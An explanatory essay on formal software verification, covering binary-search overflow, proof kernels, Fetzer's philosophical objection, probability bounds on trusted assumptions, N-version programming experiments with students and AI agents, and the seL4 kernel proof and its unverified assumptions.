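# Formally verified software and the unverified parts it depends on

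## What a proof about a program establishes

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked mathematics, that a program or system meets a written specification. A test runs the program on one input and compares the outcome with what the tester expected, while a proof covers every input. The paper *seL4*, which reports the verification of an operating-system kernel of that name, gives the example of a line of C that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and divides y by x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, execute all the code and take both branches without error. The code still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. An attempt to prove that it never divides by zero would fail on those cases.

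Researchers have produced proofs of this sort for operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, and some now propose to accept AI-written code only when it comes with a proof. A proof's value depends on its premises, and a seven-line program is enough to show most of them.

### Binary search over the integers

Binary search looks for a value, called the key, in a sorted list *a* of N entries, numbered 0 to N − 1. It compares the key with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats with the remaining half.

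```
low ← 0;  high ← N − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid ← (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:        low ← mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:   high ← mid − 1
    else:                   return mid
return −1
```

A proof needs a specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. Here it could require three things when *a* is in ascending order: the program stops; if it returns a position r, a[r] equals the key; and if it returns −1, the key is not in the list. Without the last requirement, a program that always returns −1 would also meet the specification.

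The standard proof attaches a statement to the top of the loop and shows that it holds every time execution reaches it. For binary search, the statement is that every entry before position `low` is smaller than the key and every entry after position `high` is larger. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces this method of inductive assertions to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each used it on a small program before Robert Floyd generalized it in 1967.

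1. At the start there are no entries before position 0 or after position N − 1, so the statement holds.
2. Suppose it holds and low ≤ high. Then 2·low ≤ low + high ≤ 2·high, so mid lies between low and high and is a real position in the list. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, because the list is in order, and low can move to mid + 1 without making the statement false. The case where a[mid] is larger is the mirror image.
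3. Each pass that does not return shortens the stretch from low to high by at least one entry, so the loop ends.
4. If it ends without a match, low is greater than high, and every position lies before low or after high. Every entry is then smaller or larger than the key, and −1 is the right answer.

To have this argument checked by machine, someone would write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks the proofs people write in it. The proof assistant would accept the argument. But all four steps treat low, high and mid as mathematical integers, which have no maximum. This is a choice of formal model, the mathematical description of the language, machine or world that a proof uses in place of the real thing.

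### The same program with 32 bits

Java's ordinary integer type has 32 bits and holds values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1). When a sum exceeds the maximum, the result wraps around to the bottom of the range, which is the same as subtracting 2³² (4,294,967,296).

A binary search for a key in the upper half of a list of 1.5 billion entries starts with low at 0, high at 1,499,999,999 and mid at 749,999,999, which all fit in a signed 32-bit integer. The key is larger than the entry at mid, so low becomes 750,000,000. On the second pass, low + high should be 2,249,999,999, but that is too large to fit, so the sum wraps to −2,044,967,297. Halving it gives a mid of −1,022,483,648, which is not a valid position in the list.

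This happened. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, told how the binary search he had written for Java's standard library contained the faulty midpoint line for about nine years, until it broke someone's program and a report reached Sun, the company behind Java. In Java the result is an exception that stops the search; in C the program reads outside the array, with unpredictable consequences. The textbook treatment had the same fault. Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* (1986) proved a binary search correct and then tested it, describing the corresponding line as setting m to the average of l and u, rounded down. Bloch puts the danger at lists of 2³⁰ entries or more, roughly a billion, a size nobody had in mind in the 1980s. (Strictly the shortest list that can fail has 2³⁰ + 1 entries: with 2³⁰, the largest possible sum is 2³¹ − 2, which still fits.)

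The proof's four steps still hold for the integers. The inference in step 2 that mid lies between low and high fails in Java because the plus sign there stands for a different operation from the one in the proof. The two operations agree as long as the sum stays below 2³¹, so adding the premise N ≤ 2³⁰ gives a true theorem about Java, and the old argument carries over. For years that premise held in practice, though nobody had written it down. Readers of Bloch's post have argued at length over whether the bug is in the algorithm or in the integer type, according to *a survey of binary search*, but the answer matters little once the premise is stated.

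The usual repair computes low + (high − low)/2, in which no intermediate value exceeds high. Bloch also offered a version for C and C++, which itself needed repair because it relied on a model of C that the standard does not support. In 2008 he credited Antoine Trux of Nokia with pointing out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when the sum of two signed numbers overflows.

### Five kinds of assumption

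Every result in formal verification has the form "if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, then property P holds." If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true but gives no information about P. The property may still hold by luck, as it did for every Java list of ordinary size.

The trusted base, which security engineers also call the trusted computing base, consists of everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold for the running system. It has five kinds of parts.

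| Kind of assumption | What has to be right | In the binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written statement matches what people need | It includes the clause about returning −1 |
| Model | The mathematics matches the language and the machine | Integers have 32 bits |
| Verification tools | They accept only valid proofs | The proof assistant has no fault that lets a false step through |
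| Unverified code | Code without a proof behaves as the proof assumes | The caller passes a sorted list; the compiler translates the loop faithfully |
| Hardware | The physical machine carries out its instructions | Memory returns the values stored in it |

The verification boundary separates code covered by a proof from code accepted without one. Engineers choose where to draw it, usually based on cost, and can move it later. The *seL4* paper assumes that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct, and notes that other research could remove several of these assumptions, for instance by substituting a verified compiler.

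In practice the kinds occur together. The paper's assumption about the compiler contains three claims: that GCC translates the source correctly, that the paper's formal model of C reflects the C standard, and that the model is right about one particular ARM processor. Only the first claim concerns unverified code. The other two concern the model, and they could be false even if the compiler were flawless. Writing the program inside a proof assistant does not remove the need to trust a compiler. An online guide to Lean by ammkrn points out that someone who runs a compiled Lean program trusts Lean's compiler to translate it into C correctly and a second compiler to translate the C into machine code.

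### Checking a proof and finding one

Of the five kinds, the verification tools are the one that their builders have done most to shrink, which was possible because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Someone looking for a proof faces an unlimited choice of next steps and may search for years. In a proof written out in full, each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a small, fixed set of rules, so a checker can go through the steps one at a time without any insight. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. The pair of factors is a certificate, a record of a proof or computation that a simpler program can check without trusting whatever produced it.

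A proof assistant has a large part that searches for proofs and a small part, the proof kernel, that checks whether a finished proof is valid. The search part contains tactics, which are small programs that construct pieces of a proof, and it may call external tools such as an SMT solver, which automatically decides logical formulas involving arithmetic, arrays and similar data. A mistake in the search code usually only wastes time, because the proof kernel rejects the bad proof. A mistake in the proof kernel can be a soundness bug, a fault that lets a verification tool accept a false statement, and such bugs have been found in practice.

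*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes a proof kernel of about 8,000 lines of C++ that checks Mathlib, a community library of 266,437 theorems. According to the notes, the search for a proof can be as complicated and unreliable as one likes, whether a person, a tactic or an AI system does it. Older tools did not separate searching for a proof from checking it. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) reports J Moore's remark about one of them, the prover NQTHM, that for a long time anyone wanting to believe everything it had checked would have done better to read all the proofs than to read the program, because the program was longer.

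In two designs, the correctness of every theorem depends on only a small part of the proof assistant. One of them, the LCF design, came out of a shortage of memory. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) recounts that in 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant at Stanford kept whole proofs, while the laboratory's computer could address little more than a megabyte. For the successor system, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the program carry out each step of a proof and then discard it, keeping only the theorem. A special data type, `thm`, made this safe. Its ready-made values are the axioms of the logic, and the only operations that produce new values are the rules of inference. One such operation takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B", and it fails on anything else. The programming language allows no other way to build a `thm`. Even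 a tactic with ten thousand lines of bad code cannot produce a false theorem, because it has to go through those few operations. The 1979 preface to Edinburgh LCF, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012), states the guarantee as "all values of type thm must be theorems". Isabelle, the proof assistant behind the seL4 proof, works this way.

A prover that doesn't store its proofs leaves nothing to inspect afterwards, so a sceptic has to trust the proof kernel that was running at the time. Other provers store each proof in full, so that anyone can recheck it with a small program of their own. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, named this requirement the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn. Rocq and Lean meet it. Lean also has several independent checkers, which are separately written proof kernels that recheck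 the same proofs. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes one that can recheck the whole of Mathlib while running 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel. Stored proofs can still exhaust a modern computer's memory, which is part of why both designs remain in use.

Pollack divides the reader's problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", can be answered by a machine, and these designs answer it well. The checker still depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, but one can repeat the check on different ones, and Pollack finds it "incredible" that independent platforms would all go wrong in the same way. The second question, "What theorem is it?", requires a person to read the final statement and every definition it uses, though not the proof. No checker, however small or often rewritten, could have detected that the integers in Bentley's proof differed from those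 in his readers' computers.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer used that gap to argue against program verification as a whole. In *Program verification*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 1988, he held that the field relies on an ambiguity. Deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a program that a machine can run is a causal thing, part of a physical computer, and we can learn how a physical thing will behave only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Binary search failed because of one wrong model, which Bloch could correct, but Fetzer's argument applies equally to the corrected version, since a chip can overheat regardless of what has been proved about 32-bit addition.

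In March 1989, ten verification researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had claimed just that when he wrote that pure deduction from a program's text could reveal all the consequences of running it. Fetzer also restated his position more carefully, distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is never conclusive. He denied having called verification useless and said he objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

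Put that way, the objection is correct but much less damaging. Within months, the logician Jon Barwise observed in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that the same gap exists between any mathematical model and the thing it models. If the gap alone were enough to discredit verification, it would discredit the rest of applied mathematics too. Physicists predict orbits without claiming to have proved where a satellite will be. Barwise thought that models of computers are, if anything, better than most, because people designed the machines and know how they work. He called the mistake of taking the model for the thing itself the Fallacy of Identification. A small example is reading `(low + high) / 2` in a Java program as the average of two integers, when the sum can overflow.

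The word "impossible" in Fetzer's claim is too strong if taken literally. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, notes that if the specification is true whatever happens, a one-line proof shows that any program meets it, physical or not. Such a specification, however, places no requirements on the program.

The better reply is that a conditional theorem narrows the search for a fault. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the magazine had asked to put the quarrel in perspective, wrote that a correctness proof shows only that certain kinds of error are not possible. Suppose a binary search with a machine-checked proof over 32-bit integers returns a wrong answer. The investigator can skip the loop and check whether the list was out of order, the compiler mistranslated something, the memory is failing, or the specification asked for the wrong thing. The *seL4* paper describes its own result in these terms.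 The result is "not an absolute guarantee", but it removes 7,500 lines of C from consideration, so an attacker, or an engineer trying to stop one, has only the assumptions and the specification left to study. That list is shorter than the code, but the proof does not make its items reliable, and the least reliable of them limits confidence in the whole.

Barwise expected the worst trouble where a system meets its users and surroundings. He wrote that many faults in working software are not programming errors but situations or uses the designers failed to foresee, and that a model of a computer's users and surroundings is much harder to get right than a model of the computer. Testing is the obvious way to look for such faults. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) argues that Fetzer's case works only against someone who thinks a proof makes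 testing unnecessary. He asked Gerwin Klein, of the seL4 project, what his team still tests. They test code that the proof assumes is correct and configurations that it does not cover. They also test the verified code, to see how fast it runs and whether the interface they specified is the one they intended. Paulson concludes from the record that bugs do not turn up in verified code itself. He cites Klein and a study of C compilers that found bugs only in the unverified parts of the one verified compiler. This evidence is encouraging, but the sample is small.

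## How the least trusted part limits the whole

A proof's conclusion holds if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold, but some of these assumptions are more certain than others. Let rᵢ be the probability that Aᵢ holds. For most assumptions, this is a degree of belief. For example, a compiler either translates a given program faithfully or it doesn't, so an r of 0.99 expresses how confident an assessor is that it does. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce, from the uncertainty of a coin toss, which remains even when one knows the odds.

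### Bounds for a list of assumptions

The probability that all the assumptions hold together lies between two limits:

1 − Σ(1 − rᵢ) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min rᵢ

If all the assumptions hold, the most doubtful one does too, so the probability that they all hold is at most the probability of that one. The lower limit comes from the probability that each assumption Aᵢ is false, which is 1 − rᵢ. The sum of these probabilities is at least the probability that some assumption is false, because it counts a case more than once when several assumptions fail together. The probability that all the assumptions hold is therefore at least 1 minus this sum. Neither limit depends on how the assumptions are related. If they are independent, so that learning about some of them gives no information about the rest, the probability that they all hold is the product r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, which lies between the limits.

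In an invented example, an assessor puts the probability of being correct at 0.9999 for the proof kernel, 0.999 for the hardware, 0.99 for the specification and 0.95 for a piece of unverified code that reads image files. On average, out of 10,000 such systems, one has a faulty proof kernel, 10 have faulty hardware, 100 have a wrong specification and 500 have faulty image code. If no system has more than one of these faults, 9,389 are sound. If the other faults occur only in systems that also have faulty image code, 9,500 are sound. If the faults are independent, about 9,395 are sound.

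| Change | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9389 | 0.9395 | 0.95 |
| Perfect proof kernel | 0.9390 | 0.9396 | 0.95 |
| Image code half as likely to be faulty | 0.9639 | 0.9642 | 0.975 |

The image code accounts for 0.05 of the total doubt of 0.0611, or about 82%. Years of work on the proof kernel could fix at most one system in 10,000, while some ordinary testing of the image code might fix hundreds.

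The minimum is not enough on its own, though. Ten assumptions at 0.99 each give an upper bound of 0.99, but their product is about 0.904, which is worse than for the list with the doubtful image code.

### When the guarantee goes and the system still works

A false assumption removes the guarantee without necessarily causing any harm. Java's faulty binary search, for instance, still worked on lists of ordinary size.

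Rushby separates the two events with a simple formula. Call software perfect if it will never fail, however long people use it. Perfect software contributes nothing to the probability of failure, so for a randomly chosen demand (an occasion on which the system has to act):

P(fails) = P(fails, if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

If every assumption on the list holds, including that the specification describes the right behavior, the system is perfect in the respects that the proof covers. In the example, then, the probability of imperfection is at most 0.0611. If an imperfect system fails on one demand in 1,000, the probability of failure on a given demand is at most about 0.00006.

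An assessor with no idea how often an imperfect system would fail can assume the worst and set that factor to 1. The probability of failure is then at most the probability of imperfection. Equivalently, as *What Does V&V Achieve?* (Rushby, 2010) states, the probability of perfection is a lower bound on reliability. So the 0.9389 in the example is a lower bound on the system's reliability as well as on confidence in the proof's conclusion. The 0.95 caps only the confidence that the proof supplies. The system may well be more reliable than that, and years of trouble-free service, rather than the proof, might justify believing so.

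A system can be no more reliable than its least reliable part if the failure of any part makes the whole system fail. If a computer's only disk has a 0.95 chance of lasting the year, the computer has at most a 0.95 chance of getting through the year without a repair. Software faults rarely stop the whole system the way a failed disk does. A wrong specification, for example, does damage only on inputs where the written requirement differs from the intended one.

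### Isolation, proof and redundancy

A system that needs every part to be right can be no more trustworthy than its least trusted part. Engineers can avoid this limit by changing what the system requires of that part.

Developers can isolate the least trusted part. If the image code runs in a compartment from which it cannot write to the rest of memory, it may still garble a picture, but it can't alter a payment record. A proof about payment records then no longer needs to assume that the image code is right. It must instead assume that the mechanism enforcing the compartment is right, though such a mechanism has been formally verified in the seL4 kernel. If the assessor gives this mechanism 0.999, the product rises to about 0.988 and the upper bound to 0.99. Isolation doesn't help where the rest of the system relies on the part's output. For example, isolated code that misreads the amount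 on a scanned cheque will still pass on the wrong amount.

Developers can also prove an unverified part correct, so that verification covers more of the system. This replaces the assumption that the code is right with assumptions about its specification, the formal model and the tools. If the rest of the system already depends on the same model and proof kernel, the specification may be the only new thing to trust. Someone still has to read it. Rushby lists an inconsistent specification among the hazards to formal verification, because one can prove anything from contradictory statements.

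They can also check the part's work redundantly. Suppose two proof checkers each wrongly accept 1% of bad proofs, and a user accepts a proof only if both checkers do. The probability that a bad proof gets through is 0.01 times the probability that checker B errs given that checker A has erred. If their errors are independent, the result is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If B errs whenever A does, it is 1%, and the second checker adds nothing. Overlap between faults therefore makes a second checker less useful, whereas in the list of assumptions it left more systems with no fault at all.

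Having different people write the checkers doesn't guarantee independent errors. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others for anyone to handle. Suppose that one bad proof in ten turns on an obscure rule, and that each checker accepts 10% of those and none of the rest. Each checker then accepts 1% of all bad proofs. Even if the two err independently among the obscure proofs, both accept 1% of that group, which is 0.1% of all bad proofs and ten times the figure for full independence. In general, the probability that both checkers fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Here the product is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.0009.

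### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In the 1970s and 1980s, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and others developed a form of redundancy called N-version programming. Several teams each write a version of the program from the same requirements, without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer.

Running several versions of a program promised a reliability that testing could not demonstrate. US aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby reconstructs the usual target from an example fleet of 100 aircraft that fly about 10⁷ hours in all. Dividing the risk among 100 possible catastrophic failures gives a target of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Random testing can establish failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, but Rushby cites a calculation that testing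 for rates near 10⁻⁹ could take 114,000 years. Three versions that each fail once in a thousand demands would all fail together once in a billion (10⁻⁹) if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could confirm independence at such low rates either.

An experiment could, however, refute the assumption of independence at failure rates that are easier to measure. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor.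 The students worked in Pascal from the same requirements document, which had been cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that they would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a reference program.

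Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs, judging by the test statistic the paper reports. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university does not explain the faults. The requirements called for comparing two angles, but four programmers compared their cosines. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it gives wrong answers in borderline cases. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer considered an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the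 programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry.

Voting still made failures about 17 times less frequent. A later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives the average failure rate as 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. Based on the failure counts of the 27 programs, the rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently, more than 600 times lower than for a single program.

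### The criticism, and later evidence

Avizienis and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They objected that the programmers were students on a course, that they had no required development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. Avizienis wrote that the numbers measured only a "casual programming process". He cited his own UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

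Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. They explained that the acceptance tests only screened programs that the students had already tested. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for variety. Knight and Leveson's best point was that a low number of identical faults does not establish independence, because programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input, and only failures affect a voter. The UCLA group had not published the data needed to test for independence.

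The remaining limits are ones Knight and Leveson had acknowledged themselves. They had studied a single small problem, and their result might not extend to others. A NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, partly addressed that concern. According to Knight and Leveson, it covered 20 programs from four universities and again rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that ran it.

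*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents built on 23 models each wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original requirements. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, their programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

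Majority voting among three of the agents' programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. One program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the original mean, and two other programs can easily outvote it. Voting had less effect on mistakes that the programs shared, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study, with 224 programming problems and twelve models, though none of the strongest of that year. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. For five programs from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

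### Where multiplying is legitimate

Littlewood and Rushby found an arrangement in which two probabilities can be multiplied. Their example was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor.

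Let p_A be the probability that the complex shut-down system A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple shut-down system B is imperfect. The reactor fails to shut down only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next, and it gives no information about whether A will fail on a given demand. The probability that both systems fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B. The argument does not work with B's failure rate in place of p_B, because A's failure is evidence that the demand was hard, which makes B more likely to fail too.

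A formal proof is good evidence that p_B is small, so this design combines proof with redundancy. Engineers use similar designs in aircraft, where a simple monitor watches a complex control system and triggers recovery if it detects a safety violation.

Some faults, such as a failed shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement, would make both systems fail together. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these, which makes the bound roughly C + p_A × p_B, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. With p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the product is also 10⁻⁵, and no improvement to either system can bring the bound below C. Rushby considers misunderstood requirements the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, and two programs written to the same wrong requirement will produce the same wrong answer.

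### Faults that someone looks for

All these failure rates are based on the assumption that inputs arrive by chance. Rushby notes that software always fails when an input activates a fault, so its failure rate is the probability of receiving such an input. Random tests measure that rate only if they choose inputs with the same frequencies as real use, and an attacker changes those frequencies.

One of the Virginia programs failed on two of the million test inputs. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million of their tests correspond to about twenty years of operation, so this program would fail about once a decade. But it was written for missile defence, and an enemy who knew one of those inputs and could shape the radar reflections to match it could make the program fail at will. Under such an attack, the probability of failure given imperfection in Rushby's formula rises from two in a million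 to nearly 1. His worst-case assumption, that imperfect software always fails, is then roughly accurate, and the cap on confidence in the proof is close to a cap on security.

The average security of a system's parts is a misleading measure of the whole. If nine parts would each take a year to break and the tenth would take a week, an attacker needs only a week to break the system. Removing half the faults in the nine stronger parts would not delay him.

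Redundant checks also lose some of their value against an attacker. A pair of checkers that lets through one bad proof in 10,000 is a strong defence against honest mistakes, but an attacker who submits 100,000 bad proofs should expect about ten to pass, even if the checkers err independently. If their errors are correlated, the attacker may not need to search at random. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures coincide more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which is where an attacker would look first. Most of the faulty programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues failed on only a few hundred inputs in a million. But anyone who guesses that programmers will confuse the smallest circle containing three points with the circle that passes through all three can construct a failing input on paper, using an obtuse triangle and a radius between those of the two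 circles.

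## seL4: an operating-system kernel with a proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where every instruction is allowed. It divides memory and processor time among programs and controls which of them can communicate. Ordinary programs can access only the memory the kernel has given them, but the kernel has no such limit. An attacker who gets code running inside the kernel can therefore read and change the data of every program on the machine, including formally verified ones.

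Linux, the kernel in most servers and phones, has more than 40 million lines of code, far too many to prove correct by current methods. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws in Linux that let a program gain privileges it should not have. A microkernel keeps only the mechanisms that need privileged mode, while device drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary programs. A team in Australia designed the seL4 microkernel from scratch for verification. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the team finished the proof on 29 July 2009.

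### Refinement

The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. To produce it, the team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which a tool translated into Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand from the prototype to make the kernel fast.

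For example, the scheduler picks which thread (a strand of a running program) runs next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready, or an idle thread that does nothing. In the more detailed executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority down. The C code implements those queues with pointers and linked lists.

A concrete system refines an abstract one if everything the concrete system can do is something the abstract one allows. To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R between concrete states s and abstract states σ. R might require, for instance, that a linked list in s hold the same entries as a tree in σ. They then proved the following for every operation:

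If R(s, σ) holds and the concrete operation can lead from s to s′, then the abstract operation can lead from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

The new states are again related, so the argument applies to the next operation too, and every run of the concrete kernel therefore has a matching abstract run. For anything visible from outside the kernel, R is equality. The model represents user programs as arbitrary changes to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs too.

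The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification.

The abstract description above omits the priority rule, so even a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the description. The rule is in the executable specification.

### What each link removed, and what it cost

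The proof linking the abstract and executable specifications removes the kernel's design from the trusted base. This proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these fixed errors such as missing checks on user input. About 80% of the work went into invariants, statements that must hold before and after every operation, like the one at the top of the binary-search loop.

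Because the proof extends to the C code, it removes the need to trust the programmers' hand translation. Verifying the C code uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of them. The bugs were mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and incomplete changes, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

According to the *seL4* paper, designing, writing and testing the kernel took about 30 person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Of those person-years, 11 were spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* includes exploratory work and puts the total at 25 person-years, or about $700 per line of code. The kernel-specific part cost less than $350 per line. Klein compared this with a quoted $1,000 per line for a demanding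 security certification, but conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair.

Verifying changes can also take a lot of work. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to verify. But a faster way of replying to messages, which altered less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to re-verify because it violated invariants used throughout the proof. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and that the proofs now run to well over a million lines.

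### From the C code to the binary

The 2009 theorem was about seL4's C code, so the team still had to trust their own formal model of C and the GCC compiler, which was hundreds of thousands of lines long.

They later removed both assumptions for some processors by checking the compiler's output. Developers compile the kernel with ordinary GCC. The proof assistant HOL4 helps turn the resulting machine code into logical formulas, and two SMT solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, help check that these formulas match the meaning that the Isabelle proof gives to the C code. If GCC has made a mistake, or has merely interpreted C differently, the check should fail. The linker, which assembles the final program from its compiled pieces, leaves the trusted base in the same way. (The alternative is to prove the compiler itself correct, as the builders of CompCert did.)

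In exchange, users must trust the solvers and a formal model of the processor's instructions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* states that Z3 and SONOLAR do not give as much assurance as Isabelle and HOL4. The trade is still a good one, because a compiler fault can damage the kernel by itself, whereas a solver fault does harm only if it happens to hide a real mismatch.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

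The team also proved security properties of seL4's specification, because a specification can permit something insecure. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines three of them. Integrity means that a program cannot modify data without authorisation. Availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn their information without authorisation.

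seL4 authorises access through capabilities, which are tokens that name an object, such as a piece of memory, and the rights their holder has over it. Whoever sets up the system decides who gets which capabilities. If a developer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let them overwrite each other. To reduce such mistakes, the project created a language for describing who holds which capabilities and, for some configurations, proved that an initialiser sets up the system as described.

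Refinement carries integrity over from the specification to the C code, but it does not necessarily preserve confidentiality. If a specification lets an operation return any number, an implementation that returns another program's numeric password still refines it. A confidentiality proof therefore has to rule out cases where a choice the specification leaves open could depend on a secret. The confidentiality theorem for seL4 applies only between domains, not between arbitrary threads. A domain is a group of programs to which the kernel's domain scheduler allots separate periods of time.

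### The assumptions, and two that failed

The proofs cover the kernel only once it is running. About 1,200 lines of boot code, which load the kernel and set up its first state, are unproved in the current version. If this code gave a user program access to the memory that holds the kernel's tables, the program could take over the machine even if every later operation were correct.

The remaining assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, handles entering the kernel, leaving it and accessing hardware directly. When the kernel switches between programs, it has to save one program's processor registers and restore the other's. If it misses a register, one program may see or overwrite the other's value.

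The processor also keeps copies of recently used data in caches, and recent address translations in a translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. Suppose the kernel takes a page of memory from program A and gives it to program B. If A's old translation stays in the TLB, A can still write to the page. The proof doesn't model the caches or the TLB. It assumes that the instructions managing them don't affect the kernel's own behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses those instructions correctly.

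The proof covers virtual memory only in part. It includes the page tables that separate user programs, but the kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation. The team wrote down the conditions under which this is harmless and proved that the kernel meets them, but it has not proved that the list is complete. The Foundation admits that readers have to trust the team on this.

Many devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor. A network card, for instance, places incoming packets in memory at an address its driver chooses. If the driver supplies the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel. Anyone who uses such a device must either verify its driver or confine the device with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory the device can reach. seL4 supports IOMMUs on some machines, but the proof does not cover them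 in any verified configuration.

Finally, the processor and memory have to work as the model predicts. Overheating or a cosmic ray can change a stored bit, and so can software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows it isn't allowed to access.

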